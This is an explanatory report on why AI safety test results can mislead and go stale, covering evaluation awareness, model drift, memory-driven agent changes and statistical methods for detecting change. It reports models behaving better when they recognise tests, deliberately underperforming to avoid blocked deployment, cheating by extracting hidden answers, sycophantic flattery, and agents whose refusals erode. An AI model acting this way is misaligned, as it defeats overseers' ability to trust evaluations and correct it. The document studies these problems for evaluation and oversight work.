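Researchers can change the cues that a model is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Hobbhahn (2025), who leads Apollo, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. If the result holds generally, tests make models look safer than they are.

Suppose a model recognises a fraction *a* of its tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at a rate *f* in the others and in real use. The measured rate is then (1 − *a*)*f*. If *a* is 20.6%, the real rate is 1.26 times the measured one, an error many users could tolerate, but if *a* is 95%, it is 20 times the measured one. If the model recognises exactly those tests that would have made it misbehave, the measured rate is zero whatever the real one is.

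Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that misconduct stayed frequent in several tests where metagaming was also frequent. In one test, which tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of capabilities training and o3's release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had improved or had only stopped writing such reasoning down.

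The stated purpose of a test also matters. In one version of an experiment, the model read that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, that scoring below it would. During training, reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the version where a high score would block deployment. In that version, the model deliberately did badly in 1.7% of runs after the ability training, and the released o3 did so in 10.8%. This is a problem for any developer who uses a low score as evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

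Some models cheat on tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates leading models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In one task the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to uncover hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same test software. According to eWeek's July 2026 report on the evaluation, the time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours, beyond the range where METR trusts its test, if it counted as success. A client can't use either figure to decide how long a job to give the model.

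In September 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card advises readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

### The comparison with Volkswagen

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full emissions controls during a test and polluted far more on the road. An AI model that behaves better under test creates the same problem, and repeating the test would only reproduce the misleading result.

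But Volkswagen's engineers programmed the switch, so investigators could look for the code and the company could remove it. Evaluation awareness could have developed in o3 without anyone programming it. It increased while OpenAI was rewarding the model for solving difficult tasks, and there is no separate piece of code to delete. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model not to reason about tests might only make the reasoning harder to detect.

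Volkswagen's software also worked consistently in the company's favour, while a model recognises tests only some of the time and can misjudge them. It may correctly infer that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying a dangerous instruction, and so behave worse than if it hadn't noticed the test. Testers therefore can't correct for this awareness by marking every result down by a fixed amount.

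Researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests when they measured its cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. Observing language models in real use should help too, though a model may also reason there about whether anyone is monitoring it.

### Tests built from real use

To build a test from usage records, testers sample past requests, remove personal details, run the new system on the requests and score the answers. The sample contains the misspellings and half-explained problems that people send, in realistic proportions, and probably has fewer signs of being a test than invented requests do. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic.

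Records have gaps, however. The hiring vendor's archive shows whom recruiters shortlisted, but not how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. In a recorded conversation, the user was replying to the old model, so if the new model asks a different question, the record contains no answer to it. Traffic from inside an AI company comes largely from its own staff, who use the system differently from a worried parent or a depot manager. By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 replayed requests without a failure would still allow a failure rate of up to 0.03%.

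User ratings don't fill these gaps. As *SIM-UT* points out, someone who has just played down a symptom will probably rate a reassuring reply as helpful, even when it is dangerous. Independent experts need to judge a sample of the answers. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

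### Field trials and staged release

A field trial can measure what happens to people after they receive the system's help. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the model as without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The model may have helped considerably, made no difference, or done slight harm.

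The researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the model. With no such events among 4,693 patients, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on their rate of about one in 1,600, and the true limit is higher because patients of the same officer are not independent. So even a large and careful trial can miss a harm that would affect hundreds of people in a national health service. Such a trial is much better at showing whether the tool does any good, which a benchmark cannot show.

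A system in use can also distort the outcomes people use to judge it. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as a case only if doctors had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alarm that prompted doctors to order them could therefore help create a case that then counted as a correct alarm. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded sepsis rate had not changed after the new version came into use, which makes this effect less likely.

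Silent running avoids the problem because the system works on live cases, but nobody sees its output until the outcomes are known. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions this way, but the hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care. The delivery company has no such difficulty and could run the hiring tool silently for a month while recruiters work as usual. The company would learn whether the tool works on its applications, but not what recruiters do once they can see the ranking.

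In a staged release, a small group starts using the system and the developer widens access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.6 before making the models generally available, and planned to update the card at general release. A staged release brings in real users while limiting the harm, but the first users are often experienced and friendly, and may be too few to reveal rare failures. If 1% of a million daily uses go to the new version, a failure that occurs once in a million uses will take an average of 100 days to appear.

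In the first stage, the company could use the hiring tool at one depot, where a recruiter reads every CV before looking at the ranking, so that someone can notice a bad ranking. The company would see how the tool and its recruiters work together at that depot, with the version of the model the laboratory was supplying that month.

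## How long does a test result stay true when the system changes?

Suppose the trial at the first depot goes well in June, and in December the delivery company wants to use the hiring tool everywhere based on the June results. The company can't tell whether that is safe by applying a fixed time limit to the results. The results hold until something changes the tool's behaviour, which could happen next week or not for two years, and the company may not notice when it does.

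### What can change, and who can see it

| What changes | Example in the hiring tool | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The laboratory retrains the model, or the vendor fine-tunes it | Whoever does the training | The same party |
| Serving (version drift) | The laboratory adds a safety filter | The laboratory | The laboratory |
| Model behind the name (product drift) | The laboratory sends requests for an old model to its successor | The laboratory | Anyone who reads the laboratory's announcements |
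| Instructions and tools | The vendor rewords the scoring instructions | The vendor | The vendor |
| Memory | The tool saves notes about past shortlists and reuses them | Nobody directly, since the notes depend on what users do | Anyone with access who reads the notes |
| Surroundings (distribution shift) | The depot starts hiring mechanics | Partly the delivery company | The delivery company |

The terms version drift and product drift come from *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026). In version drift, the provider changes how it serves a model but keeps the underlying model and its name. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. OpenAI writes that a few times a year it makes infrastructure changes that can alter the same model's output. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind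 a name. A client often cannot tell which has happened, because in both cases the answers change while the name stays the same.

Seemingly minor changes to instructions and tools can matter as much as a new model. For example, changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a benchmark of small games.

The delivery company has to answer to rejected applicants but controls very little of this. If the laboratory makes three changes a year that could affect the tool, and the vendor rewords its instructions every month, something changes every 24 days on average. Most of these changes will do no harm, but the company can't tell which ones from the June results.

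### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The paper's first version tested whether each model could tell if a number was prime, using 500 numbers. The March model was right 97.6% of the time and the June model 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* presented this drop as a sign that models can deteriorate.

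The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. It also tested GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", mostly without checking for factors. On this view, GPT-4 had changed its default guess without losing mathematical ability.

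Chen and colleagues added 500 composites in a revision, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The objection probably still holds, though. If the March version again got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. The team had drawn the composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model could therefore get about 70% of the composites right by spotting these easy ones and guessing "prime" for nearly everything else. The critics had excluded such easy cases by using only composites with no factor below 30.

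Scoring also explains the apparent fall in programming ability. On 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's unedited answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to wrap its code in punctuation that makes a chat window display it neatly but stops it from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March.

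The critics accepted that a change in behaviour can hurt a client as much as a loss of ability. If the hiring vendor's software is built to read "14" and the model starts returning "Rank: 14th", the tool may break even though the ranking is just as good.

Other results in the study don't depend on such quirks. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. A well-known jailbreak drew direct answers to 78% of sensitive questions in March but only 31% in June, so an old report would have overstated the June version's weakness. On a medical licensing exam, accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers changed, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. A client who compared only the average scores of two versions of a hiring tool could likewise miss that many individual applicants' results had changed.

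### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows that a provider can get good test results for a new version and still release a fault. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

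OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI ran its usual sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some in-house experts who chatted with the model said it felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, the quality that had changed. OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the positive signals from users. The user trial could not make up for the missing test, because many users enjoy flattery.

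OpenAI finished rolling out the ChatGPT update on Friday, 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Someone who tested ChatGPT on the Wednesday before the update, on Saturday and again on Monday morning would have tested three different systems. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even small updates and to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

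### The same audit a year later

An auditor outside the company has to discover such changes by repeating the audit. Facchini, at the Technical University of Munich, did this three times over 13 months, with 248,400 calls to models from five providers. In each call, a model read a startup pitch and a profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. Facchini kept each pitch the same and varied the founder, pairing each of 36 names with six universities. The names were chosen to suggest men and women from six origin groups. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua represented elite education, and Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology were less prestigious universities in the same countries. Each of the 216 combinations ran 25 times, so auditing one model on one pitch took 5,400 calls.

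The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. By September 2026, Google had shut down one of them and Mistral had retired another. The hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's model from the service Facchini had used to reach it. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name, which included a date that should have fixed the version.

Facchini measured each bias by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely the amounts vary:

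*d* = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / standard deviation.

In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so the gap was 0.47 standard deviations (*d* = 0.47). A year later, the gap was €12,966 (*d* = 0.37). If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite founder would have received more than a randomly chosen other founder 63% of the time in 2025 and 60% of the time in 2026.

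Other effects changed more. In 2025 founders with French names had an advantage over those with White American names (*d* = 0.30), and in 2026 they had none. The penalty for a Chinese university shrank from 0.24 to 0.10. Facchini tested all nine measured effects together and found that the pattern had changed (*p* = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a difference this large would appear about once in 200 audits.

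It is less clear which effects changed. The 5,400 calls used only 36 names, so they are not 5,400 independent observations. Facchini's stricter test therefore treated each name, rather than each call, as the unit of analysis and corrected for making nine comparisons. No single effect changed significantly on this test, and the corrected *p* for the fall in the elite premium was 0.585. So the study supports the claim that GPT-4.1's pattern of bias changed, but not that its preference for elite universities weakened.

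The study also cannot explain the change. The prompts were identical, character for character, so they did not cause it, but Facchini had not recorded which model the provider reported serving in 2025. OpenAI may have changed how it served GPT-4.1 or replaced the model without saying so. Facchini also developed the theory of version and product drift after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those results are consistent with the theory but do not independently test it.

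### After five weeks

Facchini ran the audit again in October 2026, five weeks after the second round, to see how much the results vary over a short time. GPT-4.1's elite premium went from 0.37 to 0.38, and none of its other effects changed detectably. This short-term stability makes the change over the year more convincing, though for three of the nine effects the one-year change was no more than twice the five-week change.

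Claude Fable 5.1 was less stable. Its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same model name, and this change passed the stricter test. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved, from 0.34 to 0.17, but that change did not pass. Its premium had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run, so this model's results may just vary a lot. Facchini reran each model only once, which isn't enough to show how much Claude's premium normally varies between runs.

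*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports another fast change. It tested whether chatbots reinforce users' delusions, and got very different results in mid-August and early October from the same models through the same interface. The models themselves may have changed between those dates, because some model names let a provider switch to an updated version without changing the name, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also found large differences between the ChatGPT website and OpenAI's interface for programmers, although OpenAI presents the two as nearly the same. GPT-4.1's results held for five weeks, and a client could have used them during that time, so the paper goes too far in concluding that safety testing is "practically for naught".

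### A bias that outlasts its evidence

The direction of the bias changed much less than its size. Facchini found that elite founders received more in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across all five providers. Six models then judged six pitches, from logistics software to health technology, and the premium passed the stricter test in 33 of the 36 combinations, with all three exceptions coming from GPT-5.6 Sol. But an auditor who applied the 2025 figures to the successor models would have been wrong about the size of the effect, and sometimes about what kind of effect it was.

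| Provider | *d*, 2025 model | *d*, 2026 successor | Gap in 2025 | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.47 | 0.34 | €16,950 | €24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

Mistral's *d* more than doubled even though the gap in euros fell, because *d* is the gap divided by the variation in the amounts, and the new model's amounts varied much less. An auditor who reported only one of the two measures could conclude that the bias had worsened or eased, depending on which one they chose.

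DeepSeek's bias toward elite founders shifted from how much money they received to how often they were funded. The 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. A regulator who checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by two thirds, although the gap in funding rates had grown nearly fivefold.

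Facchini argues that a whole class of models can share a bias because providers train on similar data, while the evidence for it covers only one model on one date. When the provider replaces that model, the bias persists but the evidence no longer applies. This theory of "evidence anchoring" fits the results, but Facchini chose the elite premium partly because it was large and common to all the models, so its persistence is less surprising than it looks. A flaw peculiar to one model, such as a tendency to misread dates in a certain format, might disappear when the provider retires that model, so an old audit can overstate a system's flaws as well as understate them.

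### How much warning clients get

A client could plan a new audit if providers announced changes early enough. Facchini examined 43 passages from the public documentation and terms of the five providers and Together AI, and compared the notice these companies promise before withdrawing a model with the notice they gave.

| Provider or host | Promised notice | Notice for the model in the study |
|---|---|---|
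| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google | None stated | About 3.5 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date found |

These figures are for generally available models, and previews often get less notice. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for GPT-4.1. All the promised periods are shorter than a year, so a client who audits once a year could lose the audited model between audits. The providers can also edit the documentation that contains these promises. None of the contracts Facchini examined guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and all of them let the provider change or discontinue the service.

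Notice of a replacement can also reach the wrong person. On 8 October 2026 Google announced in a changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A vendor's engineer might read that page, but a recruiter at the depot would not. Changes to how a model is served are even harder to follow, because providers acknowledge them but seldom give dates. Even Anthropic's promise to keep a named version fixed excludes infrastructure, safety filters and default settings.

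One person coded the passages with help from a language model. Large clients may negotiate better terms in private contracts. A client can also avoid most of the problem by downloading a model's weights and running it on its own computers. The client then decides when the model changes, but becomes responsible for the changes it makes.

### Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards

Fine-tuning a model for a particular job can weaken its safeguards even when the training examples are harmless, unlike the bad examples that led to emergent misalignment. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that training on ordinary, widely used datasets could do this unintentionally, though the effect was smaller than with malicious training. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that researchers have since reproduced the effect across several families of models with downloadable weights, including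 with methods that adjust only a small number of added weights.

One explanation is that a model's refusals depend on a small part of its weights, which training for another purpose overwrites. Keeping those weights fixed might preserve the refusals, but *SafeTune* also cites evidence that the changes behind safety and those behind ability do not separate cleanly, so protecting one may restrict the other.

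Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. Medical training made one family, UltraMedical, consistently safer and made three others less safe. In a further family, MedGemma, the effect depended on the model's size. A hospital therefore can't estimate a medical model's safety by subtracting a fixed amount from the general model's score. A hiring vendor that fine-tunes a model on old shortlists can't predict the effect on safety either, so it needs to rerun the original safety tests, including those unrelated to hiring, as well as its test of ranking accuracy.

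### Agents that change through memory

Some agents change without anyone retraining them. After each task, the agent's software has the model write a short note about what worked and saves it. When a similar task comes up, the software adds the most relevant notes to the prompt. The model's weights stay the same, but an agent tested in June has six more months of notes by December.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models collect notes from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful requests. On all three sets of tests, every model complied more often with the stored notes than without them. On harmful web browser tasks, compliance rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

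Longer prompts alone can confuse a model, so the team replaced the notes with extra instructions of equal length. GPT-4o's rate was 38% with these instructions and 51% with notes collected during use, which suggests that the content of the notes caused the difference. Each note was harmless alone, but nearly all of them described how to finish a task and none described when to refuse one. Adding more notes to the prompt made the agents less safe, and safety did not recover as they kept working. Notes about refusals helped, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

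Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a steeper decline in a coding agent's refusals. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after it had built up strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. It produced working harmful code for 0.6% of requests before those rounds and 20.6% after them. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose only to 66.9%.

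Such a change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the same team tested an agent with ten questions after every ten conversations. The agent's safety was steady through conversation 50 but had collapsed by the test at conversation 60. According to the logs, the agent had just granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds please customers. One simulation with ten questions can't show how common such collapses are. But a company that tested this agent at conversation 50 would have had a correct result that was out of date within ten conversations.

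Agents can also save programs they have written, or rewrite their own standing instructions. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gave personal assistants a fictional user's emails, calendar and financial records, and let each assistant revise its instructions, memory or tools. One assistant wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. The revised assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while otherwise identical assistants that could not change themselves failed none.

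The zero in that comparison is misleading, because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged assistant would pass and the revised one would fail. Across all the tests they tried during the search, the revised assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). These figures give a fairer estimate of the difference, although the researchers were still looking for failures.

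Self-revision also made the assistants more useful, so companies will want the feature. The revised assistants completed 47.2% of the tasks in the final tests, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged ones. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a model with an external memory succeeded on single attempts 2.6 times as often as the same model with a fixed store of documents. A test of what an agent cannot do may therefore go out of date too, which matters if someone has judged the agent too weak to be dangerous. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents also lost abilities they had mastered as they adapted to new tasks, in part because new memories crowded out old ones.

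If each of the company's 40 depots had its own copy of such a hiring agent, the copies would soon differ, and by the end of the year the company would have 40 systems to test. A recruiter who praises quick shortlists would leave different notes from one who complains about missing licences. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) points out that no single set of repeat tests fits all users of such agents, because the right behaviour depends partly on what each user has told the agent before.

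### A frozen system in a changing world

Freezing the model, the instructions and the memory still leaves the surroundings. Suppose the hiring tool misranks 1% of applications from drivers and 8% of those from mechanics. In June 95% of applicants are drivers, so the overall failure rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 8% = 1.35%.

By December the company has opened a repair workshop and 40% of applicants are mechanics. The failure rate is now

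0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 8% = 3.8%,

nearly three times as high, although nobody has touched the tool. The company could have predicted this if the June report had given separate rates for drivers and mechanics, because it knew which jobs it was about to advertise. It could not have predicted the rate for forklift operators if none had applied in June.

Epic's sepsis alarm performed differently across hospitals, and a system's performance can also change at a single site as its patients or applicants change. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) add that people find new uses for a system and adjust their behaviour to its outputs. For example, if a careers coach works out which phrases a hiring tool rewards and applicants start using them, last year's applications can become a poor sample of this year's within a single hiring season.

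The hiring tool can also distort the data for its own next test, much as the sepsis alarm could have helped create the cases it was judged on. Recruiters at the depot mostly shortlist people from the top of the tool's list. If the vendor later uses those shortlists as the correct answers, a new test could score the tool as correct when it again ranks the same strong applicants too low.

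## How can a change in a deployed system be detected?

Facchini detected a change in GPT-4.1 by repeating an audit of 5,400 calls a year later, but the delivery company wants to know within days if its hiring tool changes. It cannot see inside the laboratory or the vendor, but it can compare the tool's answers over time. In June it sends the tool a fixed set of prompts, several times each, and stores the answers. Later it sends the same prompts again and tests whether an unchanged tool could have produced both sets of answers.

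The company needs to know whether December's answers differ from June's by more than June's differ from one another. Comparing the answers word for word won't work, because two June answers to the same prompt can already differ.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test from a very simple comparison. They line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The distance between the two sets is then

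To check whether a deployed system changed between June and December, evaluators can compare its answers from the two months. They can add the average number of matches between two June answers to the average between two December answers, then subtract twice the average between a June answer and a December answer. A larger result means the two sets of answers differ more.

Suppose answers are 50 tokens long. Two answers from June match at 20 positions on average, as do two from December, but one from each month match at only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12, and it would be close to zero if nothing had changed. To find out how large a distance chance can produce, the tester pools all the answers, splits them randomly into two groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the random distances are at least as large as the real one, the difference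 is significant at the 5% level.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered. Some stored their weights less precisely, which saves memory, and others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. They asked each model to continue 25 Wikipedia passages, ten times each. The test's median power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. It nearly always detected when one model replaced another, unless both belonged to the Llama family. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after a single pass through the data, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

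In summer 2024 the team audited 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model served by a single company. All were Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so the team could run its own reference copy. It flagged an endpoint only if the answers differed from the reference at both of the usual levels of precision. It flagged 11 endpoints, while chance would explain fewer than one at the 1% threshold it used. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One model served by Perplexity differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would alter the answers.

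All the endpoints from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. The paper discloses his role and states that the team shared no results with any provider before publication. The audit compared endpoints with a reference at a single point in time, so finding out how often they change would require repeated testing.

### A single letter as a prompt

Running Gao's test every hour for a year would cost about $146 per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Their own method costs 14 cents. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some providers will return the logarithms of the highest ones. The method sends the letter "x", asks for one token back, and records these numbers. They fluctuate a little between identical requests, partly because a server processes each request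 alongside other people's. The tester therefore averages them over several requests and calculates

*S* = (1/*n*) ∑ |*a<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*|,

where *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the average log probabilities of token *i* on the two dates and *n* is the number of tokens. The same shuffling procedure shows whether *S* is larger than chance would produce.

The team compared three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. An AUC of 0.5 means that a method cannot distinguish an altered model from the original.

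| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Model Equality Testing did worse here than in Gao's experiments, probably because many of these changes were tiny, such as a single step of fine-tuning.

At that price, the team could monitor 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with downloadable weights, which clients might expect to be the most stable. The team also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

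The team found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation. That allows up to 3/6.9, or 0.43, changes per endpoint per year, by the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule. To avoid false alarms, the team reported only very large jumps, so it may have missed some of the infrastructure changes that OpenAI acknowledges.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, does not need them. At the lowest temperature a model should always give its most probable token, but on some prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied and the answer varies. A tiny change in the weights is enough to break the tie, and one of the answers then disappears. To find such prompts,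 the tester sends random short inputs three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer.

When a model is equally likely to give either of two answers to a prompt, three responses will all match by chance a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, the chance of this happening on every one is (1/4)<sup>5</sup>, or about one in 1,000. The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, with up to five prompts each, and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that requests for a Mistral model had been redirected to an entirely different model, but the other seven changes remain unconfirmed.

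### Change and danger

These tests can show that a system changed, but not that it became more dangerous. One of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 study was probably a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between their distance measure and the difference in accuracy on programming problems (*R*² = 0.392). In one case, both versions solved fewer than 10% of the problems, but the distance was large because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote strings of exclamation marks.

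Sensitive tests are cheap to run, but they also react to harmless changes. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers change their answers through undocumented settings, such as temperature and default instructions. Some newer tests therefore try to ignore these settings and detect only when one model replaces another. *KBF* (2026), which fingerprints a model by what it can recall at the edge of its knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions in its trial and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged endpoints. With so few endpoints, however, a false-alarm rate as high as 17% would be consistent with that result. Such a test would also be the wrong choice for a client worried about a new safety filter, because it would treat the filter as a harmless variation.

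A test that raises no alarm doesn't prove safety either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao's method to unofficial resellers of well-known models and warns that a pass covers only the samples tested. A provider could also recognise an unusual monitoring request, such as a lone "x", and return a stored answer, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to a provider's reputation would deter this.

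When an alarm goes off, the delivery company still has to rerun the tests that matter to it, such as the matched CVs and the white letters. At 0.86 alarms a year, rerunning them every time would be practical.

### Repeated checks without extra false alarms

The company could instead test directly for the behaviour it fears, but frequent testing is likely to produce false alarms. If it runs a fresh test at the 5% significance level every week on a tool that never changes, it should expect 2.6 false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or 93%. Testing once a year would keep that chance at 5%, but a harmful change could then go unnoticed for months.

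Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, solve this with a sequential test, which lets a tester look at the results as often as they like. The mathematics treats the test as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The tester starts with one euro. For each prompt, an automatic scorer rates the old system's answer (*b*) and the new system's answer (*b*′) on the behaviour in question, such as toxicity. The tester's money is then multiplied by

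1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′),

where φ is a small neural network that has learned from earlier prompts which scores tend to differ between the two systems. If the behaviour is the same, φ(*b*) and φ(*b*′) have the same average. The factor then averages 1, and the bet is fair.

A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning one euro into 20. So the tester declares a change when the money reaches €20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however long the test runs. If the behaviour has changed and the money grows by a factor of 1.5 with each week's prompts, the alarm comes in week eight, because 1.5<sup>8</sup> is 25.6. The company must save enough scored answers in June for this test, as it may not be able to prompt the old system later.

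Richter's team trained the safety behaviour out of three models and saved ten versions of each during training. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 5%.

To ignore small differences, a tester can divide each factor by *e*<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is the amount of change to tolerate. The team set ε to the difference that new sampling settings make, then tested five versions of Llama 3 that it had fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. All five had become more toxic on average, and the test flagged every one in every run. The most toxic version, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was further from the original than a version that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less.

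Even this test does not show whether a change is for better or worse. When the researchers compared Llama 3's translations with those of Aya-23-8B, the test nearly always raised an alarm within 100 prompts, although the new translations were much better. The tester has to check whether the scores rose or fell. The method also requires a reliable way to score the behaviour, which nobody yet has for deception, and it is likely to miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

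### The price of detecting a rare failure

Detecting a rise in the failure rate is much more expensive than detecting a change in wording, because most answers contain no failure. If the rate rises from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of scored answers required on each date is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)².

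The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power.

| Failure rate in June | Failure rate in December | Scored answers per date | Hours at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 97 | 2 |
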